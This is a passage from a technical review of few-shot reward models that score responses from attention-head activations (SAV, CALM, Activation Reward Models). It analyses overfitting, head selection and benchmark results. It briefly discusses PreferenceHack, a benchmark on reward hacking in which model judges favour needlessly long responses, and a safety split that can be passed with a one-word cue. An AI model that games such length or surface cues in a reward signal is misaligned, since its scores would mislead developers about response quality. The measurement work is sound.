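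The temperature $\tau_p$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar class. The reliability of head $m$ for class $c$ is its average lead over the strongest competing class, on the labelled examples of class $c$. A wrong answer counts as zero:

$$\rho^m_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \max\left(0,\; p^m_c(x_i) - \max_{c' \neq c} p^m_{c'}(x_i)\right)$$

For each class, CALM keeps the $k$ most reliable heads and gives them weights $w^m_c$ proportional to $\exp(\rho^m_c/\tau_w)$, where $\tau_w$ is a second temperature. The class's score is the weighted average of these heads' probabilities, and CALM predicts the class with the highest score.

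The advantage was clearest with many classes. On AudioSet, which has 527 sound classes, accuracy with the Qwen2-Audio model rose from 44.9% to 59.4%. Mehta and colleagues also tested a version with one weight per head, shared by all classes. The table compares the three on VGGSound and on LA-Spoof, a test of telling real voice recordings from synthetic ones. The LA-Spoof figures are macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses.

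| Task and model | SAV | One weight per head | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound, Qwen2-Audio | 85.6 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| VGGSound, Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| LA-Spoof, Qwen2-Audio | 72.0 | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| LA-Spoof, Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.6 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

LA-Spoof has two classes, like a scorer for good and bad responses, although neither method was built for reward modelling. On this dataset, the shared weights did better than the class-specific ones with both models. Mehta and colleagues attribute CALM's failure with Qwen2-Audio to overfitting, since it estimates many weights from few examples. The formula for $\rho^m_c$ may also contribute. Reliability for the good class depends only on good examples, so a head that favours "good" for every response gets a high weight in that class even though its output carries little information about quality. A linear probe reached 85.1 on LA-Spoof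 with Qwen2-Audio, well above both SAV and CALM.

Mehta and colleagues also replaced the chosen heads with random heads and random weights. On VGGSound with Qwen2.5-Omni, CALM's five heads reached 78.1%, while five random heads reached 27.4%. With 100 heads, the gap narrowed to 87.0% versus 79.8%. Many heads thus carry some information about the kind of sound, and selection matters most when a scorer uses only a few.

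### A linear probe on all heads

Instead of selecting heads, a developer can join all 784 activations end to end into one vector $z$ and fit a single linear probe. The probe has one weight for each of the 100,352 numbers. With labels $y_i$ of +1 for good and −1 for bad, regularised logistic regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

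The first term measures how badly the probe fits the labels, and the second, called an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. The score of a new response is $w \cdot z + b$.

The penalty is necessary because the probe has far more weights than training examples. Fitting 130 examples perfectly means solving 130 equations of the form $w \cdot z_i = y_i$ in 100,352 unknowns. Unless some examples' vectors are linear combinations of the others, a solution exists for every possible set of labels, even random ones. The same is true of 40 examples when the probe uses only one head's 128 numbers. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about quality, so the developer has to measure accuracy on other examples.

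A strong penalty makes the probe behave much like SAV's centroids. When $\lambda$ is large and the classes have equal numbers of examples, the solution approaches

$$w \approx \frac{1}{4\lambda}\left(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

so the probe simply measures how far an activation lies along the line from the bad centroid to the good one. A weaker penalty lets it adjust for correlations between the features, which can improve accuracy but takes more data to do well. The developer can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe to most of the training examples and tests it on the rest.

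The scale of the activations matters too, because a head with large outputs can dominate the sum. A common remedy is to standardise every feature with means and standard deviations from the training examples only. SAV avoids the problem by comparing the directions of activations. When Mehta and colleagues stopped normalising the length of activations in CALM, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on VGGSound fell from 88.2% to 87.0%.

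If the labels are preferences between two responses, the developer can fit a Bradley-Terry probe. The model runs once on each response, in the single-response prompt, and the probe learns from the difference between the activations for the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$:

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(w \cdot \left[z(x_i, y_{c,i}) - z(x_i, y_{r,i})\right]\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

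Here $x_i$ is the original request. The subtraction removes much of what the two responses share, such as the topic, so the probe doesn't need a single threshold that works for both easy and hard requests. After training, the probe can still score each response separately as $w \cdot z$, because the weighted difference equals the difference between the two weighted sums.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) found little difference between these two objectives. It trained both kinds of probe on 32,000 pairs of chatbot replies, using hidden states averaged over many tokens instead of head activations. On 8,000 new pairs, the probe trained on differences chose the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and the one trained on separate labels 60.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. Trained on only a hundred pairs, the two might differ more, since the penalty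 would have more influence on the result.

An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 84.5% for the probe trained on differences. The data had included both each difference and its sign-reversed copy, and a random split put one in the training set and the other in the test set in many cases. A linear probe without a constant term that classifies a difference correctly also classifies its reverse correctly, so the probe could score well on the test by memorising training examples. With 100,352 features and 130 pairs, the same mistake could produce a near-perfect test score from random labels. The developer should therefore keep everything derived from one pair, and preferably everything from one request, on the same side of the split.

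### Heads that score well by chance

Selecting 20 heads leaves far fewer weights than a probe on all of them, but the selection itself can overfit. Suppose that none of the 784 heads carries any information about quality, and that each gives random answers on 40 new examples, half of them good and half bad. The probability that a particular head gets at least 30 right is

$$P(X \geq 30) = \sum_{k=30}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \frac{1}{2^{40}} \approx 0.0011$$

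Multiplying this by 784 gives 0.87, so the developer should expect about one uninformative head to reach 75%. About 32 would reach 65%, enough to fill all 20 places. In a real model the heads are not independent, since those in the same layer receive the same residual stream. This doesn't change the expected number of uninformative heads that reach a given accuracy by chance, but it makes the actual number vary more between samples.

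Accuracy on new responses falls even if only some of the heads were selected by luck. If 20 heads voted independently and each was right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Replacing ten of them with heads that vote at random would lower this to 82%.

SAV makes the selection harder by ranking heads on the same examples that formed the centroids. With 20 examples per class, each one contributes a twentieth of its own centroid and so pulls that centroid towards itself. For a head whose output is pure noise, with $d$ independent dimensions of equal variance and $n$ examples per class, the expected accuracy on those examples is roughly

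$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = 128$ and $n = 20$, this is 96%, although the head would be right only half the time on new examples. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but ten equally important directions would still give 69%. De Senneville and colleagues ran into a related problem with four examples per class, where many heads reached 100% and the ranking could not separate them. Their own method, Head Ensemble Classifiers, ranks heads by the average probability they give to the correct class, which breaks the ties but still uses the examples that formed the centroids.

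Leave-one-out centroids remove this bias. Before classifying example $i$ from class $c$, the developer takes it out of its own centroid:

$$\mu^m_{c,-i} = \frac{n_c\, \mu^m_c - h^m(x_i)}{n_c - 1}$$

Leaving out each example when scoring it uses activations already on disk, so the model doesn't have to run again. In the two-dimensional example, leaving out (3, 4) moves the good centroid from (4, 2) to (5, 0). The similarity of (3, 4) to the good centroid then falls from 0.89 to 0.60, below its similarity of 0.80 to the bad one, so the head misclassifies it and its accuracy drops from four out of four to three out of four. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does the same with linear probes on single heads, using a probe fitted to all the other prompts to predict how accurately people respond to each one.

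The developer could instead form the centroids from half of the examples and rank the heads on the other half. This also removes the bias, but leaves fewer examples for ranking. With 20 test examples, about 16 useless heads would reach 75% accuracy by luck, compared with about one with 40. If more labels were available, luck would matter less, and with 130 test examples about one useless head would reach roughly 64%.

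Neither method makes the selected heads' scores a fair estimate of their accuracy, because the developer chose those heads for their high scores. A fair estimate requires examples that were not used to compute the centroids, rank the heads or make any other choice. For example, *HalluTracer* (2026), a method for predicting whether a model's answer is truthful, fits a logistic probe to every head, uses the training data to choose the best head in each layer, and fixes that choice before scoring the held-out examples. The developer can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure several times. The best heads' accuracies on shuffled labels show how high accuracy can get by chance with that model and those examples.

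The developer may also be able to choose heads with a larger dataset and use the few new labels only for the centroids. De Senneville and colleagues tested this on image classification tasks with ten classes and four examples per class. Their ensemble reached 94.1% with heads chosen using those 40 examples, and 93.8% with heads chosen once on ImageNet, a large general image collection. Selection was easier there than it would be for good and bad responses, because a head performing at chance on ten classes gets about 4 of 40 examples right and has practically no chance of reaching 30. Heads chosen on a large preference dataset may not suit a new criterion, and SAV's weak transfer from VLGuard to MHaluBench is a reason to test this first.

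### What the prompt format costs

Ranking 16 candidates by comparing every pair takes $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ runs of the model, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders, while the single-response format needs only 16. The paired prompts are also longer. If the request and question take 200 tokens and each response takes 500, the single-response format processes 11,200 tokens, while 240 comparisons process 288,000, about 26 times as many.

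Comparing fewer pairs takes less compute. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 candidates in 15 runs, or 30 if each pair is run in both orders, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best response. The developer can also compare every candidate with the same reference response, which takes 16 runs, or 32 in both orders. But if nearly all the candidates are better than the reference, the developer learns little about which one is best.

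Scoring each pair of replies in both orders can be essential. Kirin tested a small evaluator that takes the hidden states of two replies in a fixed order. It chose the preferred reply in 94.9% of pairs when that reply came first, but in only 19.2% when it came second. In about three quarters of the pairs, it chose whichever reply came first in both orders. Averaging its outputs over the two orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. A head-based classifier could learn a similar bias from the paired prompt, so a developer should train on each pair in both orders and average the two scores at test time.

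The advantage of the paired format is that the model can compare the responses directly. The heads at the final token can use both responses, and earlier layers can process the second response in light of the first. Kirin found at most a small benefit from considering two responses together. A network that combined both responses' hidden states was 0.7 points more accurate than one that scored them separately (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4). But the language model had processed each response separately, so this result does not measure what a paired prompt could add.

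### Votes and finer scores

Even with the single-response format, SAV's votes make a coarse reward. With twenty heads, a response can get only 21 different scores, from 0 to 20 votes for "good". Among 16 candidates, several may well get all 20 votes, and the scorer can't separate them because their scores are tied. Mitra and colleagues list this as a limitation of SAV, noting that some tasks need a finer measure of confidence than the share of heads that vote for a class.

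The similarities already contain finer information. Instead of counting votes, the developer can average the difference between the two similarities over the selected heads:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{S}} \left[ s^m(x, \text{good}) - s^m(x, \text{bad}) \right]$$

In the two-dimensional example, the activations (1, 1) and (2, 1) both produce a vote for "good", but their margins are 0.24 and 0.55. Voting and averaging probabilities classify about equally well. De Senneville and colleagues measured 93.9% accuracy for a majority vote and 94.0% for averaged probabilities, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 points on each. They did not test how well the two methods rank examples within a class, where a finer score would help most.

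The averaged margin is also a linear probe, applied to activations scaled to unit length. Its weights are the differences between the scaled centroids for the 20 selected heads, and zero for the other 764. Heads whose centroids are far apart have more influence on this average than on a vote, so a developer may want to put the margins on a common scale before averaging.

The margin measures how much more closely an activation resembles the examples labelled "good" than those labelled "bad". A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a better response, because the labels don't record degrees of quality. An excellent response written in an unusual way could therefore score below an ordinary one that is typical of the good examples.

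## How does the Activation Reward Model use head activations?

Sparse Attention Vectors compares a new response's head activations with stored averages. The Activation RM also stores averages, but it inserts them into the model, has the model judge the response, and takes the score from that judgement. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues) adapts this method from Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), which teaches a task to a model that takes both images and text. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) introduced MTV because examples with images soon fill up a prompt. Qwen-VL, one of the models used in that paper, accepts 8,192 tokens and uses 256 for each image, so it can take at most 32 images. MTV instead conveys hundreds of examples through head activations.

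### Averages from prompts with demonstrations

The developer formats each labelled example as an evaluation prompt. In front of it, the developer can place a few other examples together with their correct verdicts. Chai and colleagues call the number of these demonstrations the "shots per entry". A prompt with one shot might look like this, with the final token in bold:

> Input: Name the capital of Australia. Response A: The capital is Sydney. Response B: The capital is Canberra. Which response is more accurate? B
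>
> Input: Name the capital of Canada. Response A: The capital is Ottawa. Response B: The capital is Toronto. Which response is more accurate**?**

The model runs once on each of the $n$ prompts, and the developer averages every head's activation at the last token:

$$\mu^m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h^m(d_i, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the example to be judged and $d_i$ denotes the demonstrations before it. The last token comes before the verdict on $x_i$, so the prompt doesn't contain the correct label for $x_i$, and labels can affect the averages only through the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also came from prompts with worked examples, so the averages may similarly represent the task shown in the demonstrations.

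It is unclear how many demonstrations an Activation RM needs. According to the preprint, more shots per entry tend to help, but its figures don't support this. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 68.8% on RewardBench with two shots, 64.9% with four and 65.0% with eight. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 75.5% and 75.8% with two, four and twelve shots. Qwen's eight-shot results are identical to LLaVA's four-shot results in every column, which is presumably a copying error.

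### The search for heads to overwrite

A model with 784 heads has $2^{784}$ possible sets of heads to overwrite, far too many to try. Testing heads one at a time would miss effects that depend on several heads together. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, dealt with this problem in an image model by learning a probability of overwriting each position, and both MTV and the Activation RM adapt their procedure. Each head $m$ has a parameter $\theta_m$, and the developer repeatedly draws a random mask $a$ that marks each head with 1 (overwrite) or 0 (leave alone):

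$$a_m \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_m), \qquad \pi_m = \sigma(\theta_m)$$

To score a mask, the developer overwrites the marked heads with their averages, runs the model on a labelled validation example $x$, and takes the log-probability of the correct verdict $v$:

$$R(a) = \log P(v \mid x, a)$$

The result is 0 if the model is certain of the correct verdict and about −0.69 if it gives that verdict a probability of one half. The search looks for values of $\theta$ that make the average $R$ as high as possible. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through a random choice between 0 and 1, so the developer uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient from samples:

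$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)\right]$$

Since the entries of the mask are independent, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(a)$ with respect to $\theta_m$ is simply $a_m - \pi_m$. With $K$ sampled masks, the estimate for head $m$ is

$$g_m = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(a^k)\left(a^k_m - \pi_m\right)$$

Suppose a head has $\pi_m = 0.5$ and the developer draws four masks. The two that overwrite the head give log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4, and the two that leave it alone give −0.8 and −1.0. Then $g_m = (-0.1 - 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.15$. The estimate is positive, so the update raises $\theta_m$. Increasing $\theta_m$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of overwriting the head from 0.50 to about 0.52.

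In Huang and colleagues' version, each step uses one validation example and 32 masks, and the Adam optimiser updates $\theta$. They score only the first token of the correct answer, which suits verdicts such as "Yes" or "A". After the last step, they draw one mask and keep it. Chai and colleagues run 600 steps. With 32 masks per step, this would take 19,200 runs of the model, compared with 40 for SAV with 20 examples per class. The developer can avoid most of this work by having the model process each prompt once and then recompute only the last token for each mask. This works because causal attention prevents a change at the last token from affecting earlier positions.

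Chai and colleagues describe the method as needing no fine-tuning, so the model's weights don't change. The search still uses labels to adjust 784 parameters, and it can overfit the labelled examples. Huang and colleagues use separate data for the two stages, with 400 examples for the averages and another 100 for choosing heads in their question-answering experiments. Hojel and colleagues check the learned probabilities on held-out images every 50 steps and keep the best version. Chai and colleagues appear to take the examples for both stages from the same pool of at most 130. At one example per step, 600 steps would use each of 130 examples four or five times. They measure accuracy on other examples, so overfitting would lower the reported results rather than inflate them.

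### How stable is the search?

The gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose that overwriting a head raises the log-probability of the correct verdict by 0.02 on average. At $\pi_m = 0.5$, the expected gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.005$. If $R$ is typically around −0.69, chance differences in how many of the 32 masks include the head give $g_m$ a standard deviation of about 0.06, twelve times the expected gradient. Averaging over 600 steps would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.0025. The search can therefore find heads with large effects, but its results will often be wrong for heads with small effects. Subtracting the masks' average reward from each $R$ removes much of the noise, but neither Hojel and colleagues' formula nor Huang and colleagues' algorithm includes this correction.

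*Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated MTV searches select different heads, some of which have little or no effect on the model's predictions. The final random draw adds to the variation, since a head whose probability is still 0.5 at the end is equally likely to be selected or left out.

Ma and colleagues instead pick the 64 heads whose activations change most when demonstrations are in the prompt. On VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, finding the heads for Qwen-VL-7B took 88 seconds with their method and 6,000 seconds with MTV. Accuracy was 58.3% for their method and 45.6% for MTV. However, their method also chooses among 16 candidate vectors for each head rather than using a single average, so better head selection may explain only part of the gain.

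### The probability of the verdict as a reward

To score a new response, the developer puts it in an evaluation prompt, overwrites the selected heads $\mathcal{S}$ at the last token and takes the probability of "Yes":

$$r(x) = P\left(\text{“Yes”} \mid x,\; h^m := \mu^m \text{ for } m \in \mathcal{S}\right)$$

In the paired format, the developer compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". The prompt needs no demonstrations at this stage because the averages replace them.

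Scoring by token probability is older than the Activation RM. Chai and colleagues cite VQAScore, a method for evaluating generated images, and Generative Verifiers, which treats reward modelling as next-token prediction.

The preprint defines the reward for a single response, but in the sample prompts for all three of its preference benchmarks, the model has to answer "A" or "B". The reported accuracies are therefore probably for the paired format and may not apply to rewards for single responses, which a developer would need to rank many candidates with little compute.

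### What an overwritten head contributes

It follows from the formula, though Chai and colleagues do not test it, that the selected heads can't measure the quality of a new response. Overwriting changes a layer's attention update at the last token to

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{m \notin \mathcal{S}} W_m\, h^m + \sum_{m \in \mathcal{S}} W_m\, \mu^m$$

The second sum is the same for every response, so the edit is equivalent to removing the selected heads at the last token and adding a fixed vector in each layer. If the developer overwrote all 784 heads, every response would get the same score, because no information about the response would reach the token that produces the verdict.

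The best heads to overwrite are therefore those the model doesn't need, or whose usual output makes its judgments worse. A head that perfectly separated good responses from bad ones would rank first under SAV, but overwriting it would discard that information and make the score less accurate unless other heads carried the same information.

The averages also contain little information about which answer is correct. As a simple model, suppose that a head's activation on example $i$ is

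$$h_i = t + y_i\, d + e_i$$

where $t$ is common to all prompts for the task, $y_i$ is +1 if the correct verdict is "A" and −1 if it is "B", $d$ is the direction in which the head distinguishes the two, and $e_i$ is everything else. The average is then $t + \bar y\, d + \bar e$. Chai and colleagues' RewardBench prompts randomise which response comes first, so $\bar y$ is close to zero. With 130 examples its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{130} \approx 0.09$, so typically over 90% of the label's contribution cancels. With 12 examples the standard deviation is 0.29. What remains is mostly $t$, which might represent the criterion or the required form of the answer, or might just be the head's usual output on prompts of this kind.

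### Differences from Sparse Attention Vectors

The Activation RM stores a single average for each selected head, while SAV stores a centroid for every class. Unlike SAV, the Activation RM also depends on the verdict token. If a model tends to begin its answer with "The" or a lower-case "yes", the probability of "Yes" may be tiny even for an excellent response. The head search can correct this only if overwriting some set of heads makes the model answer in the expected form.

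The two methods also deal differently with a model whose verdicts are systematically wrong. Suppose a model always prefers the longer of two responses, and in a certain dataset the shorter one is always better. Its verdicts are then always wrong, but reversing them would give perfect accuracy. SAV can do this automatically, because it uses the labels to name its centroids. If a head's activation shows that response A is longer, it will be close to the centroid for "B is better". The Activation RM has no step that reverses the verdict. It always counts "Yes" in a response's favour, so the inserted averages have to change the verdict itself.

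One part of PreferenceHack, Chai and colleagues' benchmark for reward hacking, pairs good responses with needlessly long ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted as a judge, was right on 1.4% of these pairs, compared with 73.5% for SAV and 78.4% for the Activation RM.

### Why might overwriting heads help?

One explanation is that the averages convey the evaluation task to the model, much as a function vector can make a model give an antonym. Another is that the benefit comes from disabling the heads. If a head pushes the verdict towards the longer response, replacing its output with any suitable constant would stop this. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in this way. The abstract of the published version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* calls the technique "activation denoising", which fits disabling heads well but could also describe averaging, since averaging removes the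 variation between examples and leaves a cleaner representation of the task.

The fixed vectors may also shift verdicts towards one letter, for example by making a model that answers "A" too often answer "B" more often. Such a shift can improve accuracy, but it can't explain the 78.4% accuracy on long responses in PreferenceHack. The benchmark randomises the order of the responses, so a judge that nearly always prefers the longer one answers "A" about as often as "B". Shifting its verdicts towards either letter could raise its accuracy to about 50% at most. Silencing the heads that favour length wouldn't produce 78.4% either, unless the remaining heads favoured the better response.

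Huang and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the content of the averages matters, although their models answered questions about images instead of judging responses. With Qwen-VL-7B on VizWiz, increasing the demonstrations from four to eight per prompt raised accuracy from 45.2% to 50.4%, with a standard deviation over five random seeds below one point in both cases. Selecting the demonstrations with an algorithm instead of at random raised accuracy from 45.6% to 58.1%. Better demonstrations should make little difference if overwriting the heads only disabled them.

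Two other results from Huang and colleagues fit either explanation. They took the heads they had chosen on VizWiz for another model, VILA-1.5-8B, and used them on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, after recomputing the averages for the new task. Accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 40.6% for heads chosen on OK-VQA and 32.8% for the model alone. The shared heads could carry many kinds of task or interfere with many kinds. On VizWiz, the same model reached 57.4% with activations from a single prompt containing four demonstrations and 55.2% with averages over 100 such prompts, so averaging out the details of individual examples was evidently not essential there.

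The preprint's ablations vary the number of examples, add written reasoning and compare the method with LoRA fine-tuning, but none distinguishes between these explanations. According to the published abstract, Activation RMs are also robust to noisy examples. That doesn't distinguish between them either, because averaging dilutes a few bad examples and silencing a head hardly depends on the examples. The table lists controls that would be more informative, with what each explanation predicts for the method's gain over the unmodified model.

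| Control | Averages specify the task | Overwriting silences heads | Averages shift the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the selected heads' outputs to zero | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain probably disappears |
| Insert averages from an unrelated task | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Depends on the shift |
| Keep the heads' own outputs and add only the change in their average due to the demonstrations | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain may remain |
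| Leave the heads alone and refit the threshold between "A" and "B" | No similar gain | No similar gain | Similar gain |

Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model in other ways, because its normal output may be far from zero. Replacing it with the head's average output over ordinary text would be less disruptive. The developer should also repeat the head search for each of the first three controls, since heads chosen to work with one set of inserted vectors may not suit another. Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen heads with the original averages would show whether the search helps.

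## How accurate are these scorers with few labelled examples?

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports the main accuracy tests of Activation RMs, and of SAV as a reward model. Chai and colleagues ran both methods on RewardBench, which contains only text, and on Multimodal RewardBench, where every prompt includes an image. On both benchmarks, the Activation RM had the highest overall accuracy of any method they applied to the same open models. The gain varies a lot between types of task, and it is largest on a test that can be passed by searching for a single word.

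### Results on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public test set for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and a scorer is correct if it gives the chosen response the higher score. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the benchmark has 2,985 items in four splits: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. It includes adversarial examples, pairs of correct and buggy programs, and both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer.

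Chai and colleagues used the first 130 items of each of the four splits as labelled examples, 520 in total, and tested on the other 2,465. The two main models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accept images and text. An appendix adds Granite Vision 3.1, which has 2 billion parameters. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, from the 2025 preprint.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | LLaVA, 7B | Granite, 2B |
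|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | 72.0 | 57.9 | 50.7 |
| Judge with 8 examples in the prompt | 74.6 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Majority of three written judgements | 71.5 | 57.7 | – |
| Token probability without steering | 50.1 | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples | 73.6 | – | – |
| SAV | 74.5 | 64.5 | – |
| Activation RM | 77.2 | 68.8 | 58.2 |

The Activation RM came first with all three models, beating the plain judge by 5 points with Qwen, 11 with LLaVA and 7 with Granite. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o scored 87.6%, so the Activation RM closed about a third of the gap between the plain Qwen judge and GPT-4o.

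The low scores for token probability without steering are surprising. A model asked to reply with "A" or "B" normally gives the more probable letter, so comparing the two probabilities should be about as accurate as reading the reply. Yet Qwen's accuracy was 72.0% as a judge and 50.1% by token probability. Either this baseline used a different prompt, such as a yes-or-no question about each response, or something went wrong with it. The Activation RM, which adds steering to token-probability scoring, is 27 points more accurate than this baseline but only about 5 points more accurate than Qwen as an ordinary judge, so the 27-point gap probably overstates the benefit of steering.

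### Which pairs account for the gain?

Multiplying each accuracy by the size of its split gives the number of pairs each method judged correctly. The table compares the Activation RM with the judge that sees no examples. The last three columns give the change in the number of correctly judged pairs.

| Split | Test pairs | Qwen, judge | Qwen, Activation RM | Qwen | LLaVA | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
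| Chat | 228 | 88.2% | 94.7% | +15 | +13 | +44 |
| Chat Hard | 326 | 58.6% | 57.1% | −5 | +32 | −19 |
| Safety | 610 | 75.9% | 78.0% | +13 | +13 | +108 |
| Reasoning | 1,301 | 70.6% | 78.9% | +107 | +211 | +51 |
| All | 2,465 | 72.0% | 77.2% | +130 | +269 | +184 |

(*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) both list Safety as the largest split and give Reasoning 740 items. The percentages in the preprint correspond to whole numbers of pairs only if the sizes are the other way round.)

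For the two 7B models, about four fifths of the gain comes from Reasoning, which makes up more than half of the test pairs. Averaging the four splits equally reduces Qwen's gain over the plain judge from 5.3 points to 3.9, and its lead over the judge with eight examples from 2.7 points to 1.7. That judge was more accurate than the Activation RM on Safety (80.0% against 78.0%) and on Chat Hard (61.3% against 57.1%).

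A few labels did little to help on Chat Hard, where the Activation RM clearly beat the judge only with LLaVA. Even there, accuracy rose from 40.5%, which is worse than guessing, to 50.3%, which is about chance. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 57.1%, but that is a difference of five pairs, too few to show that the method does harm. Chat Hard is closer than the other splits to the problem developers want a reward model to solve, because its preferred responses are often the less flattering ones.

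The gain on Reasoning is harder to interpret. The labelled examples may have helped the models recognise correct mathematics and code. But benchmark designers often produce many pairs by the same procedure, and these pairs may share a regularity unrelated to correctness. A method that sees 130 labelled pairs from a split can learn such a regularity, while a judge without examples can't. Separate results for mathematics and code, or for each source of pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

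### A one-word cue in Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 items covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering (VQA). Human experts labelled most of the long responses, and the labels for short answers come from the answer keys of existing datasets. Chai and colleagues again used up to 130 items per split as labelled examples and reported mathematics and coding separately. The last row of the table leaves out the safety split and weights the others by number of test pairs.

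| Split | Qwen, judge | Qwen, SAV | Qwen, Activation RM | LLaVA, judge | LLaVA, SAV | LLaVA, Activation RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.9 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 49.9 |
| Preference | 64.9 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Knowledge | 59.2 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Mathematics | 57.0 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 54.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 50.6 |
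| Safety | 79.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 4.9 | 40.3 | 81.6 |
| VQA | 75.0 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 53.8 |
| Overall without safety | 65.5 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 50.6 |

The safety split accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without that split, the Activation RM's advantage over Qwen's judge falls to 0.6 points, and with LLaVA the Activation RM is 2.3 points worse than the judge. SAV with Qwen is less accurate than the plain judge on every split except safety, where its accuracy is 100%.

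A perfect score is possible because of how Yasunaga and colleagues built the safety split. They took 508 pairs from PAIRS, a dataset for measuring social bias, and 500 from Hateful Memes, a dataset for detecting offensive images. The licence of Hateful Memes kept those 500 pairs out of the public release. Chai and colleagues evidently tested on PAIRS alone, since most of the safety percentages in the preprint fit a test set of 378 pairs, which is the 508 from PAIRS minus 130.

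A typical PAIRS prompt shows a picture of a person and asks whether that person is rich or poor. Nobody can tell from appearance alone, so Yasunaga and colleagues made "unclear" the chosen response in every pair. The rejected response is always a guess, such as "rich" or "poor". A scorer can therefore judge every pair correctly by scoring "unclear" higher, without using the picture or any information about bias.

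Models can easily learn from examples to prefer "unclear" to a guess, but weaker models do the opposite without them. LLaVA-OneVision's judge chose the guess in about 95% of pairs. Yasunaga and colleagues found the same tendency in Llava-1.5-13B, which chose "unclear" in 20.1% of pairs, and Llama 3.2 11B, which chose it in 20.9%, compared with 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small set of labelled examples raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 4.9% to 81.6%, so a few labels can reverse a strong and consistent preference. This would be useful to a developer who wants a judge to reward unbiased answers, but it is not evidence that the scorer can recognise unsafe responses in general.

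SAV's 40.3% with LLaVA doesn't fit this account. SAV can reverse a model's systematic preference, so LLaVA's tendency to choose guesses shouldn't lower SAV's score. If some heads encode which slot contains "unclear", SAV should do very well, and if none do, it should score about 50%. With 378 pairs, 40.3% is almost four standard errors below 50%.

### Does the method work best on well-specified tasks?

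Chai and colleagues emphasise consistent gains on safety, which they attribute to "taskness". By this they mean that a few examples specify safety better than they specify a broad subject such as mathematics.

The multimodal results fit this idea, since "prefer the answer 'unclear'" is a very narrow criterion. RewardBench is a better test because its safety split has no such simple answer key, and the two 7B models show the opposite pattern on it. Accuracy on Safety rose by 2.1 points with each of them, while accuracy on Reasoning, which is poorly specified under this explanation, rose by 8.2 points with Qwen and 16.2 with LLaVA. Only Granite matched the prediction, gaining 17.7 points on Safety and 3.9 on Reasoning. PreferenceHack, the benchmark of deliberately biased responses, has narrow criteria and large gains, but its pairs also contain strong surface cues.

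### Twelve examples or 130?

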